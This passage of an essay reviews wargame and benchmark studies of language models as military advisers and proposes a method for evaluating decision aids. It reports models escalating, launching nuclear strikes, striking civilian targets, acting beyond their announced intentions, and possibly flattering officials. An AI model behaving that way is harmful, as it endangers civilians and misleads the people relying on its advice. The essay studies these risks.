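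The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, suggests that senior officials might have got answers from chatbots calling their plan excellent, since language models tend to produce flattering responses. He presents this as easy to imagine, and there is no evidence that anyone asked a model whether to go to war.

The best evidence would be the successive versions of the American war plan for Iran. If planners cut their estimate of the war's length after Maven became available, while their assumptions about Iran's reaction stayed the same, the software probably made the war look easier. If the estimate changed only after the short war of 2025, that war's success would be the more likely cause. Notes from the February meetings would show whether anyone cited targeting speed as a reason to attack, and why the politicians dismissed the warning about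 the strait.

Investigators could use Maven's records to answer the questions about the campaign. For each of the 13,000 targets, they would need to know who or what proposed it, how old the evidence was, how long people reviewed the target, and which objective it was meant to serve. They could then compare the strikes of the first week with those of the fifth. A growing share of targets with no stated objective would support Feldstein's explanation, while targets that served several conflicting objectives from the first day would support Schmitt's.

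## What wargames show about AI advice in crises and foreign policy

Researchers can't rerun the Iran war without the Maven Smart System to see whether American leaders would have chosen differently, so to repeat a crisis they have to use a wargame. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, says in an interview with the institution that a wargame combines human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. Typically, players read a briefing, argue about what to do and choose a move. A control team then works out what happens next, and play continues.

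A wargame can change policy. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) gives the example of Proud Prophet, a 1983 American game that ended in a simulated nuclear war and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

Researchers combine wargames with AI in three main ways. In model-only games, language models play every side. In comparison games, people and models face the same scenario separately, and researchers compare their choices. In advised games, people make decisions with advice from AI. Only advised games test a decision aid directly, because they include a person who can accept, change or ignore the advice.

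### Models playing each other

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early wargame played only by language models. Eight copies of the same model each ran a fictional nation for 14 simulated days. Every day a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Rivera and colleagues tested five models, all now old, ten times in each of three scenarios, which began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack.

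Each nation's score was the sum of points for its actions: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. Every model escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly later. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat occasionally launched nuclear weapons, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did.

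The score is a sum, so a nation that takes many milder actions can score higher than one that takes a few much worse ones. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 without any violent acts. Llama-2-Chat sometimes used nuclear weapons but averaged only 4.4 because it took far fewer actions.

Two years later, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) put three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, into simulated nuclear crises. The models played the leaders of two fictional powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

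On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options, described in words, that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also gave every nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

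At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model ever chose one. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
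| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86 percent of games | 64 percent | 79 percent |
| Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 64 percent | 36 percent | 29 percent |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | Never | 14 percent | 7 percent |

The last row makes GPT-5.2 look more reckless than it was. The model reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser nuclear action. Gemini chose all-out war once, on the fourth turn of a game.

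The models also differed in how often their actions matched their announcements. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but most of its more serious moves went further than it had announced. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only about half the time. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side used a nuclear weapon. When Claude played itself, the game turned nuclear on turn 4 and ended by turn 7.

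Deadlines had the largest apparent effect. The scenario set a time limit in 12 of the games. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline, counting both sides of the game against itself, and in all eight with one. Opponents did not predict the change because they had learned to expect restraint.

That gap is probably not due to chance, but the deadline may not be the only cause. The games with time limits also used different scenarios from the open-ended ones, including one about a regime's survival and another about fear of a first strike. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Running the same crisis with and without a time limit would do so. Even so, a defence ministry that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have judged it cautious and learned nothing about its advice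 on the last day of an ultimatum.

Model-only games can also measure harm to civilians. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts with three models. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. All three models sometimes broke the legal rule against attacking civilian objects, and the expected civilian harm from their strikes rose as the crises went on. If differences this large persist in newer models, a government's choice of supplier will affect how much its AI's draft recommendations endanger civilians.

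### The models or the rules of the game?

The strongest reply to Payne is *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, published in War on the Rocks by two wargame specialists, Panda and Reddie (2026). They admire the experiment's design but think commentators have misread it. Analysts run wargames to learn how people reason under pressure, so the discussion afterwards matters as much as the moves. A game between language models yields data about those models but provides little evidence about a nuclear crisis with people in charge, as they would be in any likely crisis.

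Panda and Reddie also doubt that the escalation is surprising. Language models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept a defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate how ready they are to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, while officials voice their doubts in private, so those doubts can't enter the training data. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise finds that abstract games of this kind offer limited insight into real escalation.

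This objection is right about crises run by people, but it is weaker if the question is whether to buy a language model as an adviser, because the buyer then needs data about language models. A model that offers no concessions in any of its 13 games may also leave them off the list of options it gives a president, though the games cannot show whether the president would notice the omission.

Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the rules of wargames lead AI players to escalate. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, both played by AI. When the players set their own aims, they found ways out of the crisis, and they did so again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told Red to resolve the dispute on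 its own terms, the game went nuclear.

The researchers don't claim to know the cause, because they ran each version only a few times and because their games, unlike Payne's, let players write any move instead of picking from a menu. They propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one model, varying only the menu and the goal.

Payne's scoring rules are another possible cause. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. The rules also reduced both sides' forces, but a model that offered a concession while its opponent attacked would have lost territory. A real government would also have to consider things such as civilian deaths and lost allies.

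A game whose instructions penalised escalation produced the opposite behaviour. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports on a November 2025 exercise in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and other senior military representatives in a crisis over a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters. ChatGPT never made a direct nuclear threat, and instead used legal claims, export bans, staged video and deniable underwater operations. The model, scenario and opponents all differed from Payne's, so the penalty may not explain everything, but the instructions matter enough that it is hard to call escalation a fixed trait of language models.

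Experts who reviewed the game thought the model was more measured and predictable than Russia's real leaders. They also found its moves consistent from turn to turn, but not always building towards a clear outcome. At one point it proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment, which served no apparent Russian aim. Wolfe recommends giving the model a clear strategic objective at the start. But in League and Dawson's game, the nuclear strikes followed an explicit objective. A decision aid probably needs both a stated objective and a stated limit on what it may risk to achieve it.

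### Models compared with people

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest of the comparison games. In it, 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds worked in 48 teams to advise a US president during a fictional standoff between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, to limit damage to the carrier group and to avoid escalation.

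On the first move, teams set the rules for opening fire and for using a new AI weapon. On the second, they learned that the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and had to plan a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o separately played the same two moves, each simulating whole teams of players in 80 games.

The models chose many of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did: 16 for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All the simulated teams were more inclined than people to hold fire unless the other side shot first. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets, and after the misfire all three models favoured a surge in arms production.

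On this count GPT-3.5 resembled people most, but the count gives firing on Chinese vessels the same weight as each of the other 20 actions. A model can therefore score well while differing from people on the choice that could start a war. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two models to fire on the vessels, and it did so more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation.

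In the simulated discussions, players made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the team's choices. When someone asks a model for a debate among imaginary advisers, the advisers may therefore agree only because one model wrote all their parts. The three models tested are now well out of date, and Lamparth and colleagues expect newer ones to produce better arguments.

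Longer simulated discussions also led the models to choose more actions, moving them further from the human average. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes a similar pattern in another Taiwan game. An AI council produced long lists that covered almost every angle, including evacuation, humanitarian aid and public messages, while the human council made a few large decisions about the problems it saw as most pressing.

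A long list might remind a tired council of an evacuation plan it had forgotten, or might distract it from the one decision that matters. Lamparth's game cannot show which, because its designers made sure no action was best. Teams stated the end state they wanted, but their first move did not affect the second, so the game could not show whether any team was getting closer to its goal.

### Multiple-choice diplomacy

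Asking a model multiple-choice questions costs much less than running a wargame. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, worked with the company Scale AI on a benchmark of this kind. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) apply it to eight models in *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*. According to ChinaTalk's *$25k Contest*, the benchmark has 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, in which the model answers for a particular country. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* reports 66,473 data points.

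CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that Gemini 1.5, Qwen2 and the smaller of two Llama models tended to recommend escalation, while Claude, GPT, Mistral's model and the larger Llama tended to recommend de-escalation. All eight models recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. If that holds for models in use, an American official and a Chinese official could describe the same crisis and get different advice.

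The benchmark measures models' leanings rather than the quality of their judgment. An earlier version of the paper, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), states that foreign policy decisions of this kind often have no objectively correct answer. A hawkish reply might be sound in one crisis and disastrous in another, and a multiple-choice test does not show what would happen after the reply.

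The evidence also lags behind the technology. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* added the Chinese model DeepSeek as part of a plan to keep the results up to date, but the eight models in the 2026 paper all date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 would perform.

Results for Anthropic's models carry over poorly from one test to another. Claude 2.0 was among the least escalatory models in Rivera's game, and Claude 3.5 tended towards restraint in the CSIS benchmark. In a Good Start Labs test using the board game Diplomacy, cited by ChinaTalk, Claude often preferred peace to victory. But Claude Sonnet 4 used nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games in Payne's study. Both the versions and the tests differed, so either could explain the change. A ministry would have to test the exact version it plans to use, on tasks like its own.

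### People advised by AI

An exercise at the US Army Command and General Staff College on 12 November 2025 comes closest to testing a working decision aid. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* describes two groups of 16 officer-students who planned a campaign to restore access to the sea in the Indo-Pacific, then wargamed their plan. They used a language model on Vantage, the Army's data platform. The model's makers had loaded it with the scenario, the relevant manuals and tables of missile hit probabilities.

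Staff officers entered their moves in a spreadsheet. The model replied with 800 to 1,200 words describing the results, including losses, new positions, fuel stocks and new intelligence. The officers spent 60 to 90 seconds checking the reply, corrected it where necessary and began the next turn.

The two groups with AI completed nine full turns between them in under three hours, or four or five each. Teams working by hand completed one or two each in the same time. The gain was therefore between twofold and fivefold, and the article claims fivefold. The groups with AI also identified 40 percent more risks and "branches", which are alternative plans in case events unfold differently. On the sixth turn, the model identified a coming fuel shortage at a forward base that the supply planners had missed.

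The fuel shortage is a convincing example of how an aid can be useful, since a force that runs out of fuel fails whatever its strategy. The article's claim that nine turns were worth 900 ordinary ones is much less convincing. It is based on counting the hundreds of random simulations inside each turn. Repeated simulations give a better estimate of a move's odds, but a turn is valuable because people have to respond to what the enemy has just done, and the officers did that nine times.

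The instructors and students who ran the exercise also wrote the article, and do not report assigning the groups at random. The AI groups had extra preparation, so they may have done better for reasons other than the AI. Senior observers judged only the plans, which they found comparable to those of experienced headquarters. Like the DASH experiments, the exercise measured how quickly and thoroughly a staff prepares.

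The game could not easily have measured more, because the model also determined the result of each move. Officers had to correct it when it underestimated enemy missile salvos and when its loss estimates were too optimistic. A victory in the game is weak evidence for a plan if the same software helped write the plan and then determined whether it worked.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports two crisis games from early 2023 that used random assignment. The 29 players, each with at least ten years in national security, advised a fictional country whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear rival. In half of the experiment, players knew how far the rival had built AI into its armed forces and government, and in the other half they did not. Over three rounds of rising violence, players chose from 24 possible responses and rated the risk of nuclear war.

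In a CSIS wargame with 29 players, those who were unsure about the rival's AI did not differ significantly from the others in their overall strategy, in how hard they pressed the rival at first or in how they judged the nuclear risk. Both groups mixed diplomacy with other kinds of pressure. In the last round, after heavy conventional attacks, the unsure players hit back harder. With so few players, CSIS could easily have missed real differences, and after so many comparisons, one significant result could be due to chance.

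In its wargames, CSIS varied what players knew about the enemy's software. No player received an AI decision aid, so the games did not test whether AI advice leads to better decisions.

Schneider's games at Hoover put an AI system on the players' own side. The journalist Joshua Keating took part in one in late 2025. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes his role as a senior Chinese military official during a crisis over Taiwan. The fleet had a new AI hub that could tell friend from foe and coordinate every ship's defences. The hub had been 95 percent accurate in tests but had never been used in combat. Players had to recommend whether to switch it on and how much to let it do.

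Every group switched to or stayed with a setting that required a human order before the system fired, and kept it however dangerous the crisis became. This is consistent with Lushenko's survey, in which officers were reluctant to trust AI with full control. The script still had the system malfunction a few days later and kill American personnel. The game tests how much authority people will give a machine in a crisis, and a system that waits for an order to fire is at least similar to a decision aid. But the game doesn't compare these groups with teams that had no AI.

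The table shows what the main studies scored. "Options" covers both how many options players produced and which ones they chose.

| Study | Who played | Speed | Options | Escalation | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Models only | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Payne | Models only | No | Yes | Yes | Only a winner, mostly by territory |
| Lamparth and colleagues | People and models, separately | No | Yes | Yes | No, though teams named one |
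| Jensen and colleagues | Models answering questions | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Staff college exercise (Small Wars Journal) | People with an aid | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Crisis games (CSIS) | People facing a rival with AI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hoover game (Keating) | People with an AI defence system | No | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |

None of these studies randomly assigned a decision aid to some teams and not others, then scored how close each team came to its end state. So they cannot settle the argument between the advocates of speed and their critics. The staff college exercise supports the claim that AI makes planning faster and more thorough. Payne's games support the worry that time pressure can change a model's advice for the worse, though they included no person who could reject that advice.

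The last column is hard to fill because somebody has to decide how the enemy government reacts. CSIS fixed the rival's moves in advance so that the crisis worsened whatever the players did, which meant no advice could have ended it. At the staff college, a language model supplied the reactions. Organisers can score an end state only if the players' choices can change it and someone credible plays the other side.

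## How to judge a decision aid by the end state

The existing wargames did not test whether a decision aid helps a staff reach its end state. *From Reliability to Fit*, a paper from the US Army War College, suggests why people measure other things: "Faster is easy to measure; however, better is not." If software labels a vehicle as a tank, someone can in principle check the label and retrain the software if it was wrong, but nobody can check a campaign plan that way.

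An invented crisis shows what a fuller evaluation would involve. A large country's navy has closed an island state's only port in a dispute over fishing grounds. An allied government sends a naval task force, whose staff uses a decision aid that suggests actions such as escorting a convoy, jamming a radar or boarding a patrol boat. Evaluators want to know whether the aid helps end the blockade.

### Write down the aim first

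Before anyone switches the aid on, the allied government writes down an end state that an outsider could check. It requires that merchant ships have used the port without escorts for 30 days in a row, that neither country has attacked the other's territory, and that the neighbour has agreed to arbitration over the fishing grounds. The government also lists signs of progress, such as cheaper ship insurance or blockading warships going home, and signs of setbacks, such as the neighbour calling up reservists, moving missiles to the coast or cancelling talks.

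A good statement of the outcome takes several attempts to write. In a worked example in ALSSA's handbook, planners refine it three times before choosing what to measure.

The government should also date the list. DeWees (2018), in *Modern Solution, Ancient Problem*, argues that people replace the hard question of what effect an action had with easier ones, such as what effect they wanted or what they can see here and now. A dated list makes it harder for a staff to wait until after the fighting and then choose the measures that improved.

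If ministers refuse to commit to an end state, evaluators can still measure the aid's speed and accuracy, but they cannot judge whether it serves the policy. They should report the refusal because, if the institutional view is right, the refusal matters more than anything the software does.

### Draw the chain and its delays

The next task is to trace how a recommendation could lead to the end state. Suppose the aid suggests jamming the radar of a warship that guards the port's northern channel. An officer approves within minutes, and the jamming starts within the hour. By the next day the staff can see whether merchant ships got through. The neighbour may take a week to respond, either by withdrawing the warship or sending three more, and may take months to decide about arbitration.

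For each link, the evaluators choose one or two measures and write down how long to wait before reading them. These delays set the minimum length of the test. A three-day exercise cannot show whether reinforcements arrived in the second week unless the organisers run simulated time faster than real time.

The neighbour's response needs the most care. DeWees notes that people tend to overestimate how afraid an enemy will be and underestimate how angry it will be, so a staff's own guess about that response is its least reliable.

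### Choose a comparison

The simplest comparison is with the same staff working without the aid. Because people improve with practice, half the staffs should start with the aid and half without it. This practice effect was a weakness of DASH-1.

Few commanders would withhold a useful tool at random in a real war, but software often arrives in batches, and a lottery can decide who gets it first. Suppose 12 headquarters will receive the aid, four each quarter. For the first two quarters, evaluators can compare the headquarters that have it with those still waiting, in the same war and under the same rules. This comparison would have helped in Somalia, where the strike rules and the software changed within nine months of each other. With only 12 headquarters, evaluators couldn't measure small effects on an end state, but they could detect a large change in how often staffs reject recommendations.

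The Pentagon could have done this in 2026. Air Force Times reports that in a March memo, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg pushed every branch of the armed forces to adopt Maven by September. Drawing lots for the order of delivery would have cost very little.

Evaluators also have to test people and software together. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes a study in which nurses judged which patients were emergencies. Nurses working alone easily handled some routine cases that the algorithm got wrong, but when they saw its misleading predictions, they consistently misclassified the same cases. Separate tests of the nurses and the algorithm would have suggested that each could correct the other's mistakes.

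In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue that evaluators should test a targeting model together with its data, screens, operators and command structure, at the pace of real operations. AI companies mostly test models in controlled, static settings, and those tests show little about how a tired officer would handle thousands of outputs.

### Count what the staff turns down

A strike leaves a record almost automatically, but a decision not to strike may leave none. Evaluators should therefore log every recommendation the staff rejects and every decision to wait, with a short reason for each.

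The reasons for rejection matter more than the number of rejections, because a high rejection rate could mean either that the staff is using its judgment or that the aid is bad. If many entries read "valid, but serves no objective", the aid has probably learned to pursue the wrong thing. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how this could happen during training, if developers accidentally reward a system for low-value targets because those are easy to confirm.

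Evaluators also have to follow up a sample of the cases in which the staff chose not to act. If the staff left a patrol boat alone, for example, evaluators should find out whether it went home or sank a fishing boat the next day. Otherwise the record will include results only for the cases in which the staff acted.

### Check the results afterwards

Larry Lewis thinks checking the answer afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine gave it, and he has spent much of his career doing such checks. According to Just Security's *Larry Lewis*, he analysed real operations for a decade and was the main author of many of the Pentagon's joint lessons-learned studies. He and Sarah Sewall wrote a study of civilian casualties for the American commanders David Petraeus, Stanley McChrystal and Eric Olson. He now leads work on civilian harm at CNA, a research organisation, where he also founded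 a centre on autonomy and AI, according to Lawfare's *Larry Lewis*.

His argument applies to every step in the chain. People and software both make mistakes that look reasonable at the time, and a force that never reviews the results of its strikes will repeat them. Requiring a person to approve each strike cannot replace this review, because the approval comes before anyone knows the result.

The people who check the outcome should not be the ones who planned the action. They also need to know whether the aid was used, which the Pentagon rarely tells outsiders.

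Checking also takes staff. In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Special Operations*, Robinson, Egel and Brown (2019) found rigorous assessment especially hard for small headquarters. Their method reduces the work by using public data and the reports that operators and intelligence officers already write. In the blockade, commercial ship-tracking data and insurance prices would cover much of the scorecard.

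### A scorecard for the blockade

Suppose evaluators run the blockade crisis many times as a wargame, each game covering 90 simulated days. Half the teams have the aid. The figures below are invented, and every row except the last gives an average per game.

| Link | Measure | When to read it | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Recommendations produced | Daily | 1,200 | 3,600 |
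| Decision | Approved | Daily | 600 | 2,700 |
| Decision | Rejected | Daily | 400 | 700 |
| Decision | Staff chose to wait | Daily | 200 | 200 |
| Action | Approved actions carried out properly | Next day | 90 percent | 95 percent |
| Effect | Blockading ships disabled or driven off | After 3 days | 6 | 14 |
| Response | Extra warships the neighbour sent | After 2 weeks | 3 | 18 |
| Response | Days on which the governments held talks | Monthly | 12 | 4 |
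| End state | Merchant ships reaching the port in the last week (40 before the crisis) | End of game | 22 | 12 |
| End state | Games that reached the end state | End of game | 50 percent | 35 percent |

With the aid, the blockade ends up four ships larger, because the task force removes 14 ships and the neighbour sends 18 to replace them. Without the aid, it ends up three ships smaller, because the task force removes six and the neighbour sends only three. A staff that looked only at the first week would still recommend buying the aid, because throughput triples, the task force carries out its actions more reliably, and it removes more than twice as many blockading ships.

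The decision rows show a possible cause. Teams without the aid approved half of the recommendations they saw, while teams with it approved three quarters. Both groups chose to wait the same number of times, but that was one recommendation in six without the aid and one in 18 with it.

Another possible explanation is that the aid suggests more provocative actions than people do, and the number of recommendations does not matter. To test this, more teams could use the same aid with a limit of 1,200 recommendations per game. If their results matched those of the teams without the aid, the volume of recommendations would be the likely problem, whereas if the neighbour still sent 18 ships, that would suggest the problem was the content of the advice.

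### How many games a fair test needs

In the scorecard, the share of games that reach the end state falls from 50 to 35 percent. With ten games in each group, chance could easily produce a drop that large. Evaluators therefore have to decide in advance how large a change they want to detect and how often they are willing to be wrong.

By convention, researchers accept a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80 percent chance, called the power, of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. The number of games needed in each group, or arm, is then approximately

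*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The square brackets contain the random variation in a yes-or-no result. For a fall from 50 to 35 percent,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 166.4

Rounded up, that is 167 games per arm, or 334 in all. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so smaller changes take many more games to detect. Detecting a fall to 30 percent would take 91 games per arm, a fall to 40 percent 385, and a fall to 45 percent about 1,560.

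If a game takes a day and a ministry runs four at a time, 334 games take 84 working days. With five players in each team, they take 1,670 person-days. That is a lot for a university but not for an armed force that plans to use the aid in war.

Existing games are much smaller. The largest comparison of people and language models had 48 human teams. If half of those teams had used an aid, the study would have had less than one chance in five of detecting a fall from 50 to 35 percent.

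To test the three views against each other, evaluators would also have to give half the teams a clear end state and half a vague one. If the institutional view is right, the aid should help the teams with a clear end state much more. Measuring whether the aid's effect depends on the clarity of the end state takes about four times as many games as measuring an effect of the same size for the aid alone, which here means more than 1,300.

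### Cheaper designs

Each team could play two similar crises, one with the aid and one without, and so serve as its own comparison. This would cut the number of teams needed from 334 to 167, even if a team's two results were uncorrelated. In practice, good teams tend to do well in both crises, which reduces the number further. With a correlation of 0.3, about 117 teams would be enough. Evaluators would have to randomise which crisis comes first and which one the team plays with the aid, because teams learn how the adversary behaves.

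Simpler games also help. The European Leadership Network recommends experimental wargames that keep only the rules needed to test one variable, such as whether players have an AI aid. These can be played dozens or even hundreds more times than a traditional game. A simplified blockade game might leave out fuel and weather, but it would still have to let the neighbour escalate or negotiate.

Experts could also score how close each game came to the end state instead of recording only success or failure. A team that reopened the port but failed to get arbitration would then get partial credit. If the true scores followed a bell curve and the experts scored without error, the study would need about 106 games per arm instead of 167. If a fifth of the variation in scores came from scoring error, the number would rise to about 133.

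The experts scoring the games should not know which teams had the aid. AI-assisted plans are often long and tidy, so a scorer could guess. To prevent this, someone would have to rewrite every game as a plain log of actions and events before the scoring.

The cheapest option is to have a language model play the neighbour, since human experts for red teams are scarce and a model can play many more games. But the invented aid failed because of how the neighbour responded, and a model that tends to escalate could make any busy staff look reckless. Evaluators could use several models with different instructions, then have human experts play the neighbour in perhaps one game in ten. If the aid helps against some adversaries and hurts against others, the evaluators should report that rather than an average.

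The adversary should also run on a different model from the aid. Otherwise the aid may do well because it is good at predicting its own model's behavior.

### When results arrive late

In a real campaign, many things besides the aid affect the end state, and the result appears long after the decision. Randomly assigning the aid to some staffs deals with the first problem, because an outside event, such as the collapse of a neighbour's economy, affects staffs with and without the aid. The delay is harder to deal with, because people have to wait for the result and then work out which of their decisions caused it.

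In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied people attempting this in a naval game. The analysis covers 26 adults under 40, all of whom played video games. Each player commanded five aircraft for up to seven minutes, dividing them between protecting a carrier and attacking the enemy's. Every minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend and another recommended how many to send to attack. The player had 30 seconds to decide. The final score appeared at the end of the game. Each player completed six games after two practice rounds.

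Neither adviser gave the best advice. Players scored highest when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending them immediately and in a batch. The timing of the attack mattered much less.

Many players who had attacked early switched to attacking late after bad games, but did so far less often after good ones. They often failed to move towards the defensive timing that would have raised their scores, and after heavy losses they tended to become more cautious overall. In effect, they corrected for the attack adviser's advice when the defence adviser's advice was lowering their scores more.

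This evidence suggests but does not show that the delay caused the mistake, because Parakh and Feigh did not run a version with immediate feedback. They also inferred blame from what players changed, but a player might have held back the attack to save aircraft for defence without blaming either adviser. Players could also see a running score, which gave them some feedback before the end.

Still, a headquarters faces a much longer delay and many more tools. In the blockade, officers who saw 18 new warships arrive might replace the jamming software because jamming was the last thing they tried. Using the decision rows of the scorecard, they would look at the number of approvals instead. With a comparison group, they could see whether the warships would have come anyway.

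### Is war too unpredictable to score?

In the 2000s, American officers argued about a similar idea called effects-based operations. Planners started from the effect a commander wanted to have on an enemy and worked back to the actions that would produce it, treating the enemy as a system of connected parts. In 2008 General James Mattis, head of US Joint Forces Command, ordered his command to stop using the term and the associated methods.

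Mattis argues in *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations* that an enemy has free will, so nobody can reliably predict how its leaders or society will respond to an attack. In his view, effects-based operations required knowledge of the enemy that nobody could have, led to larger headquarters whose staff wanted more information, and left subordinates with unclear orders. His main example is Israel's 2006 war against Hezbollah, in which some Israeli officers believed that precise air attacks could paralyse the enemy with little or no ground fighting.

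The example is weaker than Mattis makes it. He accepts that Israel did badly for several reasons, and a single war cannot show how much the planning method contributed.

His general point about prediction is sound, and it counts most against any decision aid that claims to forecast how a government will react. It counts less against evaluation, because a trial only has to record what the neighbour did in the blockade, with and without the aid, rather than predict it.

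Mattis kept the parts of the method that an evaluation needs: clear statements of achievable ends, periodic assessments of progress towards objectives, and constant feedback. He also accepted effects-based analysis for "closed systems" such as power grids and railways, where engineers can measure a strike's effects. The river bridge discussed earlier belongs to such a system, unlike the enemy cabinet.

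Air Force officers argue in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Improvisation Won't Do It* that the approach could have helped prevent the disaster in Iraq, because planners would have had to name the outcome they wanted and work out what it required. General Franks had planned only for the major fighting. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Assault on EBO* reports that the Air Force later reaffirmed the approach in its doctrine, on the grounds that desired ends should drive operations.

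Naming the end state in advance is useful even when nobody can predict the route to it. But a staff that draws the chain from recommendation to end state may grow attached to it and start treating it as a forecast. Evaluators should treat each link as a guess they expect to revise. A dozen measures are probably enough, since tracking 200 would recreate the swollen headquarters that Mattis complained about.

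DeWees is more hopeful about measurement. He suggests that AI could track fear and anger in an adversary's messages, voices and faces for weeks after an attack, across a wider area than any staff could watch. Software can count the ships in a port every day without the bias of an analyst who wants to please a general. Reading emotions from faces is much less reliable, and even a frightened government may refuse to negotiate.

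### Outcome measures can mislead too

Goodhart's law applies to outcome measures as well as output measures. In Vietnam, American commanders wanted low estimates of enemy strength, an outcome measure, and for a time they received them. In the blockade, a task force that knew its superiors were tracking arrivals at the port could raise the count by escorting empty ships into the harbour.

In *Embracing the Fog of War*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Connable (2012) examined how the United States assessed its campaigns in Vietnam and Afghanistan. He found that the centralised, quantitative approach struggles with the unpredictable conditions of a counterinsurgency, and proposed "contextual assessment" instead.

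The criticism applies to the scorecard, because twelve merchant ships a week could mean that the blockade is tight, that a storm has closed the channel, or that the island has found another route. Averaging over many games hides these differences, so evaluators should keep a written account of each game beside the numbers. But with written accounts alone, a staff could easily explain away any bad result, so evaluators still need the comparison group.

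Some measures, such as war-risk insurance premiums, are harder to manipulate than others, because an insurer that underestimates the danger loses money. People outside the task force should collect the data, and the government should use several measures that no single trick can improve together. For example, sending empty ships would raise the number of arrivals but would not bring the neighbour to arbitration.

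According to an article in Small Wars Journal, the US Army probably could not do this work now. The article argues that doctrine explains the process of assessment but not how to design an indicator, collect the evidence or judge change over time, and that better technology will not fix this. The criticism of doctrine seems a little harsh, since ALSSA's handbook contains worked examples. The shortage of trained analysts is a more serious obstacle, because the Army would need them to run a trial.

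### Who tests military AI now

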